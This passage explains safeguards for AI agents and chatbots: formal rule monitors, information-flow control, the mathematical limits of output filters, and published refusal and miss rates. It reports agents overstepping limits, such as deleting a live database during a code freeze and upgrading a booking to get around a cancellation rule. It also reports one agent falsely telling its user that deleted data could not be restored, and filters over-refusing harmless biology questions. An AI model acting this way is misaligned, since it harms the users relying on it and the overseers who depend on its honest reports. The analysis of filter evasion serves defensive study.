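Without the rules, the analyser quickly found leaks, such as private data in an email to an outsider. With the rules and the confirmation steps, it found none. It still found useful sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants. This check matters because rules that blocked everything would also prevent every leak.

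The search can be complete because the Alloy model contains labels instead of text. An email can be worded in countless ways, so no sample of test emails could cover them all, but the Alloy model labels its contents as either private to the recipient or not. With three tools and up to five calls, there are only 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 possible orders, and a computer can check each one with every combination of labels.

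The result applies only to the modelled sequences. The analyser would miss a leak that needed more steps than the limit, although a leak of this kind usually needs only a read and a send. The analyser also takes the labels as given, which is a more serious limitation. If the calendar program marks a private event as public, or a tool that claims only to read data also sends it to its maker, the rules will let the data through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that the coverage of information-flow control in general depends on accurate labels at every boundary. As of January 2026, Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

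### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-part system from Princeton University and the software company Snowflake that does enforce such rules.

The first is a set of formal rules, which a language model drafts from a company's policy documents and people then correct and complete. For an airline, one rule is that the agent must check before every cancellation that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. Preparing the rules took a few hours for each of the study's three sets of tasks, which had 24, 33 and 41 rules.

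The second part is a plan with branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it", which a model writes before the agent calls any tool. A program called Dafny tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules, gives each tool acceptable inputs and never gets stuck. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.

The third part is an action monitor. Mathematical proofs establish what this kind of program can guarantee. It checks each proposed tool call against the rules and the record of earlier calls, and blocks any call that would break a rule. The agent can depart from the plan as long as it follows the rules. If a call is blocked, the agent can use the plan to find another way to continue.

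He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. Fifty concerned airline bookings and 114 retail orders. The other 43 came from Toolathlon, a collection of long tasks, and involved work such as managing files and editing documents. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

| Tasks | Safeguard | Completed | Completed without a violation | Violations | Cost per task |
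|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | None | 64% | 52% | 11 | $0.32 |
| Airline | Second-model judge | 70% | 54% | 11 | $0.33 |
| Airline | Soteria | 88% | 88% | 0 | $0.80 |
| Retail | None | 54% | 47% | 17 | $0.37 |
| Retail | Second-model judge | 43% | 39% | 16 | $0.35 |
| Retail | Soteria | 90% | 90% | 0 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | None | 30% | 12% | 34 | $0.97 |
| Toolathlon | Second-model judge | 21% | 9% | 23 | $0.90 |
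| Toolathlon | Soteria | 19% | 19% | 0 | $0.43 |

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models because its monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had 27 violations with an unchecked plan, 22 with checked plans built from reusable parts, and none once the team added the monitor.

The plan seems to help mainly with finishing the task. Without it, Opus often looked up everything it needed for a retail order and then transferred the customer to a human. In one exchange, Opus stopped after 11 calls without completing it, but with Soteria it completed the exchange in the same number of calls.

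An agent with zero violations broke none of the written rules, but it may still have broken the airline's policy. In one airline task, an agent without safeguards upgraded a booking to business class, apparently to make it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The policy doesn't permit this workaround, according to He and colleagues. But their cancellation rule accepts any booking that is in business class when the agent looks it up, so an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and checked whether any flights had been flown would seem to pass. The team also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. This is reasonable in development, but it gave the final rules an advantage that rules for a new product would lack.

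Soteria's gain in task success is less certain than the absence of violations. He and colleagues ran most tests only once. They repeated the airline tasks five times, using GPT-5.4-mini and allowing only three attempts at each plan. Soteria succeeded in 50.8 per cent of these tasks on average, compared with 48.0 per cent for AgentSpec, an older rule-based monitor, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

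Soteria increased the cost of the airline and retail tasks for all four models because it wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Opus's costs rose by about 150 per cent on the airline tasks and 70 per cent on the retail tasks. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and running them with Soteria cost less than running them with no safeguard.

### A second model as judge

The second-model judge in the table is NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia. It used a language model to check each proposed call against the written policy, and blocked any call the model classified as noncompliant. Such a judge is easy to add because nobody has to write formal rules.

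The judge did not help much. Across the four models and 207 tasks, the published counts add up to 305 violations without a safeguard and 249 with the judge, a fall of 18 per cent. One reason may be that the same language model acted as both agent and judge. A model that misapplies the cancellation policy when proposing a call may well misapply it again when checking the call. A different or stronger judge might do better, although language models from different companies also make many of the same errors.

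Formal rules don't guarantee a better result either. AgentSpec and another rule-based monitor still left 212 and 223 violations, not far below the judge's total. One difficulty is that some rules require a future action, such as a Toolathlon rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. Blocking forbidden calls can't make the agent perform a missing one. Soteria therefore checks that the plan includes the later step, and checks again at the end of the task. The calendar assistant's rule about emailing every attendee needs the same two checks.

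A judge can still be useful where nobody can write a formal rule, for example to catch an email that is rude or gives a false reason for a change. A company could use the monitor to check actions against rules and the judge to check the meaning of the text.

### An instruction and a permission

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent deleted the database anyway, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

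The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, wrote that it had panicked at empty query results and had run commands without authorisation. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible confession as easily as a false claim that data cannot be restored.

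A more useful cause, according to SaaStr's account, is that the app used one database for both development and live data, and the agent had permission to change it. The freeze existed only as text among the rest of the model's input.

The same model had to follow all eleven warnings, and a single failure of that model could make all of them ineffective, so they were not eleven separate barriers.

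Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read its data only through a read-only copy.

This separation meets the three conditions for a barrier far better than an instruction does. It is effective because the agent lacks permission to delete live data. It is independent because the database checks permissions without using the model, so a misleading prompt cannot change the outcome. An auditor can test it by running a delete command from the agent's account and confirming that the database rejects it.

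Some routes to the live data remain. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies changes in the database's structure to the live database. If the agent removed a column during development, publishing can delete the real column and its contents. Replit flags such changes, offers a test on a copy and waits for the user's approval. That approval is the last barrier on this route, and the user may give it without reading the warning. The restriction also covers only databases that Replit manages. If a user connects another database with a password that the agent can use, the user has to limit that password's permissions separately.

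SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze. A user who wants the agent to keep working on one part of an app while another stays frozen needs narrower permissions. The service could, for example, make the frozen files read-only until the user lifts the freeze.

Permissions also work only if someone sets them up correctly. Fortune (2026) describes a user, Grigorev, whose coding agent erased a live system because a setup mistake on a new laptop led it to misidentify what was safe to delete. He had let the agent make and carry out the changes without his usual checks. Support staff at Amazon's cloud service helped him restore the data. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete the live system, the attempt would have produced only an error message.

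### Do such rules cripple general agents?

An airline can list what its booking agent may do, but nobody can write rules in advance for every task a general assistant might be given, from booking a flight to editing a film. Critics can therefore object that formal rules suit narrow agents but would make general ones nearly useless. The results on Toolathlon, a broader set of tasks, give this objection some support. Soteria reduced the share of tasks that Opus completed from 30 to 19 per cent, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 16 to 9 per cent. These figures include tasks completed with violations.

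Doshi and colleagues largely accept the objection. They chose a narrow agent because a general agent's wide scope makes it hard to state precise safety requirements. They argue that narrow agents are still valuable in companies, for work such as rescheduling meetings, and that a guarantee is worth some loss of autonomy. Developers can also make the rules stricter or looser depending on the stakes. For the most dangerous work, they suggest giving agents very little autonomy or not using them at all.

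FLOWSH is more ambitious because it applies information-flow rules to an agent that can run almost any command on a computer. Nobody can reliably predict what such a command will do, so FLOWSH runs it in a closed environment and tracks which files and websites it reads. It holds back file changes until the command finishes, then applies them if the labels allow it and otherwise asks the user. It checks each message to the internet before sending it, because sending can't be undone.

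Suppose an agent is comparing a confidential design with published research, and one of the papers contains a planted instruction to install a program that would send the design to an attacker. FLOWSH lets the agent download and search the papers without interruption. It stops at the installation and tells the user what could leak. An agent that asked for approval before every command would interrupt the user several times, and the dangerous request would look much like the others.

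Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive closed environment that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. On 17 office tasks, FLOWSH cut the number of approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 and lowered the agent's completion rate by 7.9 percentage points. On a set of programming tasks, it cut approvals by a factor of 22.5 and lowered the completion rate by 9.7 points. In a separate test without human approval, none of the 19 planted attacks succeeded.

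Fewer requests should also make each approval more useful. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also found that users pay less attention as requests accumulate.

Long tasks are harder for this approach because once an agent has read something private, everything it does afterwards carries the private label. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls this "label creep". If an agent makes ten calls and the third reads a private file, the label affects eight of them. If the private read is equally likely to be any of the ten calls, the label affects 55 per cent of them on average.

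Gregory and colleagues simulated thousands of tasks to find out whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent this loss of usefulness. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents helped. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, because an agent that never received the private data could continue freely, but adding agents can mean many more connections to monitor. Five agents that can all contact one another have 10 connections, and 20 agents have 190. No arrangement fully prevented the loss. The simulation involved no language models and never allowed a label to be removed, so its results are better evidence of how labels spread than of how many tasks a real agent would fail.

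The remedy is to remove a label once the data no longer needs it, for example after ordinary code has reduced a private calendar to a list of free hours. A fixed conversion like this is easy to approve once and reuse. A general agent will also write summaries that nobody planned for, and a person or another model must check whether each is safe to release.

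## What an output filter can guarantee

The calendar assistant's rules worked because software could check labels and recipients without understanding the text. With a chatbot, software often has only text to check, so the maker relies on an output filter that reads each finished reply and blocks or passes it. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove when such a filter can be perfect, meaning that it blocks every forbidden reply and passes all others. For some policies, no perfect filter is possible.

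### Generators, policies and filters

The proof needs three definitions. A generator is a program that takes a prompt and a random seed, always finishes, and returns a string of characters. A policy is a set of forbidden strings. A filter is a program that reads a prompt and an output, always finishes, and blocks or passes the output. A filter may be a language model.

A perfect filter never passes a forbidden reply and never blocks a permitted one. Avoiding only one of these mistakes is easy, because a filter can simply block every reply or pass every reply.

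A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. The algorithm may be extremely slow as long as it always finishes. "No reply may exceed 500 characters" is decidable because a program can count the characters. A policy can be completely clear and still be undecidable.

The theorem applies to a generator that can produce every finite string:

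- A perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable.
- If the policy is undecidable, every filter gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. A filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

### The proof

If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as the filter. The converse is harder to prove. Suppose somebody has a perfect filter and wants to know whether the policy forbids a string w.

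1. The filter expects a prompt as well as an output, so the person needs a prompt that can lead to w.
2. She runs the generator on every pair of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until it produces w. The search must end, because the generator can produce every string.
3. She gives the filter that prompt together with w. The filter is perfect, so it blocks w if the policy forbids it and passes w otherwise.

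These steps work for any string and always finish, so they are an algorithm that decides the policy. If no such algorithm exists, there can be no perfect filter either.

The second part of the theorem can be proved by contradiction. If a filter for an undecidable policy made only a million mistakes, a programmer could list those million strings and reverse the filter's verdict on each. The corrected program would always be right, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. The same argument rules out any other finite number, so the filter must make infinitely many mistakes. A filter that never passes a forbidden output must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

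### Banned phrases and deleted files

A fixed list of banned phrases is a decidable policy. A program can enforce it perfectly and quickly by reading the text once and blocking it if any listed phrase appears. But the filter is perfect only with respect to the list. If a meal planner's filter bans the word "bleach", it would correctly pass a recipe that uses a brand name for bleach, because the policy doesn't ban that name.

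Now take a policy for a code generator that forbids any program that deletes a file when someone runs it. The policy is clear, but it is undecidable because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs for ever. A perfect filter for file deletion would be such an algorithm:

1. Take any program, Q.
2. Write a new program that first runs Q in a simulation, where Q cannot touch any real files, and then deletes a file called report.txt.
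3. If Q stops, the new program reaches its last line and deletes the file. If Q runs for ever, the new program never gets that far.
4. A perfect filter would therefore block the new program exactly when Q stops, which would solve the halting problem.

Amer and colleagues prove that every policy that judges programs only by their actions is undecidable, unless it forbids all programs or none. A small change to the policy can make it decidable. For example, if the policy forbids only programs that delete a file within their first million steps, a filter can run each program in a closed environment for a million steps and check whether it deletes a file. But the filter would permit a program that deletes the file later.

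Truth can be undecidable too. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no filter can block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one. The paper also covers messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but only for an imaginary recipient who can run any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues note that this is not a theorem about persuasion. It also doesn't show that "unsafe medical advice" is undecidable, since that phrase doesn't define a set of strings until somebody specifies what counts as unsafe.

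### Stopping the deletion instead

An action monitor can enforce the file policy exactly. It sits between the running program and the computer's files, stops any attempt to delete a file, and allows every other action. No file is deleted, and programs that don't try to delete files run without interruption.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the monitor has an easier task. It only has to detect a deletion when the program attempts one, while the filter has to predict from the code whether a deletion will ever happen. The permissions and tool-call rules for agents have the same advantage.

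The guarantee holds only if someone has listed every harmful action and the monitor can see and stop every action the program takes. If the list contains only "delete", a program can still destroy a file by overwriting it with blanks. The guarantee also fails if the program can reach the files by a route that bypasses the monitor.

A monitor also loses its advantage when the harm is in the text. Suppose an agent must not send emails that contain false statements. The monitor can hold back an email, but it must judge the text before releasing it, so it faces the same problem as a filter. Amer and colleagues prove that if the policy on the text is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly at the moment of delivery. This supports giving an agent both a monitor for its actions and a judge for its text, though a chatbot that only produces text has no actions to monitor.

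### What the theorem leaves open

Real products have a maximum reply length, so the set of possible replies is finite. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle, because a table could list the right verdict for each reply. With replies of 1,000 tokens (chunks of text) and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. For an undecidable policy, no single method can fill in the table correctly for every maximum length. The theorem does not rule out a small, fast, perfect filter for a particular product.

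The theorem also gives no average error rate, because infinitely many mistakes can all be on strings that nobody will ever see. Amer and colleagues show this by taking a finite set of outputs that covers 99.9 per cent of what the product produces in practice. A filter that passes the permitted members of this set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks at most 0.1 per cent of traffic. Such a filter exists for every policy, but no general method can build it when the policy is undecidable.

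The theorem refutes a promise of perfection, but it is little help in judging whether a particular filter is good enough. In practice it may matter most to auditors, because if a policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no algorithm can determine from any given filter's code whether the filter blocks all of them. Engineers can sometimes prove that a particular filter does, but regulators cannot have a tool that checks every filter.

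### Filters with limited computing time

A decidable policy has a perfect filter, but that filter may be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have to be fast. Its main theorem is about filters on prompts. For any source of varied harmless prompts, there is a model that can be made to produce harmful output by prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the harmless ones.

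The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computing to solve, and using many computers provides no shortcut. The model has enough time to solve one, but the filter does not. Ball and colleagues consider a weaker filter realistic because a company with an equally powerful filter could use it instead of the untrusted model, and would then have to make the filter itself safe.

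Two further theorems also apply to slower filters, but only when the model works with the attacker through a shared secret or a public key. They assume that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and public-key encryption exist. A fourth theorem concerns output filters. For every model, there is another that produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. A hypothetical judge of consequences, which neither the model nor the filter can consult, determines what is harmful.

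The cryptographic assumptions are fairly standard. It is less certain that real models resemble the ones in the proofs. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models are contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. This is a fair warning to a company that runs a model it does not trust. It is less relevant to a wrong insulin dose or a recipe with bleach, because these can hurt a person only if she can read them, and a filter can then read them too. The output theorem fits better where harm is hard to foresee, as in one of the paper's examples, a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers.

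The results also assume that the filter cannot see inside the model. They do not apply to a filter that reads the model's internal activity, but this does not prove that such a filter works.

### Writing the requirement as an error rate

Amer and colleagues conclude that if a rule defines forbidden outputs by their meaning or effect, inspecting outputs cannot exactly meet the requirement "the system must never produce X". They advise policymakers to set a tolerated error rate instead, for a specified pattern of use and a specified adversary, and to name who reviews the mistakes.

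A meal planner might have two requirements. At most 1 in 10,000 recipes can be dangerous when the requests are a random sample of last month's, and a skilled tester with 40 hours must be unable to find a reliable way to get a poisonous one. By the 3/n rule, testing the first requirement takes about 30,000 checked recipes with no failures, while the second has to be tested by someone who is trying to break the product.

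The two halves have to be separate because an average says little about someone who chooses inputs on purpose. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound for this. If a share α of uses comes from an adversary who gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and each such output does damage of at least λ, then

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ.

Suppose a product handles 10 million messages a day, one in a million comes from a determined attacker, and half of those attempts succeed. Then five forbidden outputs get through each day, even if the filter scores 99.99 per cent on ordinary traffic.

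The requirement should also count the harm from outputs that the filter wrongly blocks. A filter that is too sensitive to mentions of bleach and ammonia may block a warning never to mix them as well as a recipe for poison. Amer and colleagues argue that such losses must count as more than an inconvenience in a safety case, because the missing reply may be the one that someone needed to avoid danger. They don't show that any particular filter has done this. Their argument implies that a maker has to check for both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed outputs before calling a filter cautious, but not that blocking less is safer.

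### Ten million messages a day

Even small error rates produce large numbers of mistakes. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the 10 million daily messages is harmful, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest:

harmful: 10,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000, of which 1 per cent, or 10, pass

harmless: 9,999,000, of which 0.1 per cent, or about 10,000, are blocked

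The filter blocks about 11,000 messages, of which only 990 (9 per cent) are harmful. It is accurate on both kinds of message, but harmless messages are so much more common that they make up most of what it blocks.

Most filters give each message a score and block it above some threshold, so the maker can trade one error for the other. The first and last rows below are invented alternatives:

| Setting | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Harmful that pass, per day | Harmless blocked, per day |
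|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 0.01% | 50 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 1% | 1 | 100,000 |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one stops 40 more harmful messages and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 225 for each harmful message stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one blocks 10,000 harmless messages for each additional harmful one stopped. Blocking that many is easy to justify if the harmful message would help someone build a biological weapon, but hard if it is a rude joke. A company that uses the same threshold for both kinds of message has probably set it wrong for at least one of them.

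### Published error rates

Companies publish more about how often their filters block than about how often they miss harmful content. The most detailed figures are for Anthropic's filter against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in December 2025 that ran the filter on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. A detector that needs little compute read the model's internal activity and sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier, a two-stage arrangement like Ash's. Together they flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, so at most 0.05 per cent were wrongly flagged.

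The company had reported 0.38 per cent for its first version. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it flagged only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to have come before the new design. The reduction in computing is clearer, since the new filter uses 3.5 per cent as much as the rebuilt one.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to defeat the new filter, and found one serious weakness. This does not mean the filter misses 1 in 198,000 attacks, because a weakness counted as serious only if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, and anyone who finds one can use it again. The result also does not prove that the new filter is harder to defeat than the older one, in which testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 weaknesses on average,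 and one or none about 12 per cent of the time if each attempt were independent.

The paper's closest figure to a miss rate comes from about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information. With a threshold that flagged 0.1 per cent of ordinary chats, about 1.4 per cent of the attempts succeeded against the internal detector alone. That is close to the middle row of the table, but new attempts may be harder to catch than recorded ones.

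Miss rates for images vary widely by subject. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts written to produce forbidden images. With the larger safety system around the main model, 77.0 per cent of prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9 per cent, and 1.09 per cent produced a forbidden image that a user would have seen. The safe images gave the filters nothing to catch. Among the remaining prompts, the share that got through was

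1.09 / (21.9 + 1.09) ≈ 4.7 per cent.

The same calculation gives 0.6 per cent for sexual images and 22 per cent for images that would assist wrongdoing. The true rates could be higher, because some of the blocked prompts might have produced safe images. The rates also come from small counts, as the percentages for wrongdoing are consistent with 7 forbidden images from about 245 prompts. OpenAI does not report how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests.

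SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a much higher miss rate in an outside test of OpenAI's language model, using biology prompts, after its limited release in June 2026. The model and its filters together refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts and answered 99 per cent of the safe ones. The best products refuse more than 90 per cent of the high-risk prompts. Answering a high-risk prompt is not necessarily dangerous, and OpenAI argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, with safeguards at several of them. That argument is reasonable for the final harm, but if a third of high-risk prompts get through at one step, the other safeguards still have a lot to stop.

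These figures are hard to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that there is no common standard for evaluating filters. Its own comparison used 7,232 prompts and no replies, so it did not directly test output filtering. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter that other companies can build into their products. The filter's scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. Each score averages over all possible thresholds, so a developer cannot use it to calculate how many harmful messages the filter will miss at the threshold she uses.

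Misses are also harder to count than wrong refusals. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) had two AI judges from different families grade language models' replies. The judges agreed closely on how often the models refused harmless requests, but differed substantially on how often the models complied with harmful ones. A refusal is easy to recognise, but to identify compliance a judge has to decide how much a partial or vague answer would help someone do harm.

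### The price of a wrong block

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how much a strict filter setting can limit a product. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it deliberately blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months while it refined the filter.

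The safeguards refused many harmless questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a test on GPQA Diamond, an ordinary exam of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures, and 93.18 per cent when an older Claude model answered the refused questions. The safeguards must therefore have refused at least 37 per cent of the questions.

In August, Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that some users could see roughly 60 per cent fewer interventions on cybersecurity. The founder of one company that routes requests between models told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these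 interventions. Neither percentage gives the share of harmless questions the filter still blocks, because Anthropic has not published the number it started from. Anthropic also checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests, but gave no miss rate.

Passing a question to a weaker model makes each wrong block less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. The filter can therefore use a stricter threshold for the same total disruption. This helps less with work that needs the stronger model, and in August Anthropic was still blocking requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which drug researchers need.

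The company offers researchers looser filters on some of its models once it has verified who they are. If only one in a million messages from verified researchers were harmful, the 99 per cent filter would block about 1,000 harmless messages for each harmful one it caught, compared with about 10 among the general public. A looser threshold would then make sense for the researchers, provided that attackers cannot easily pass the verification.
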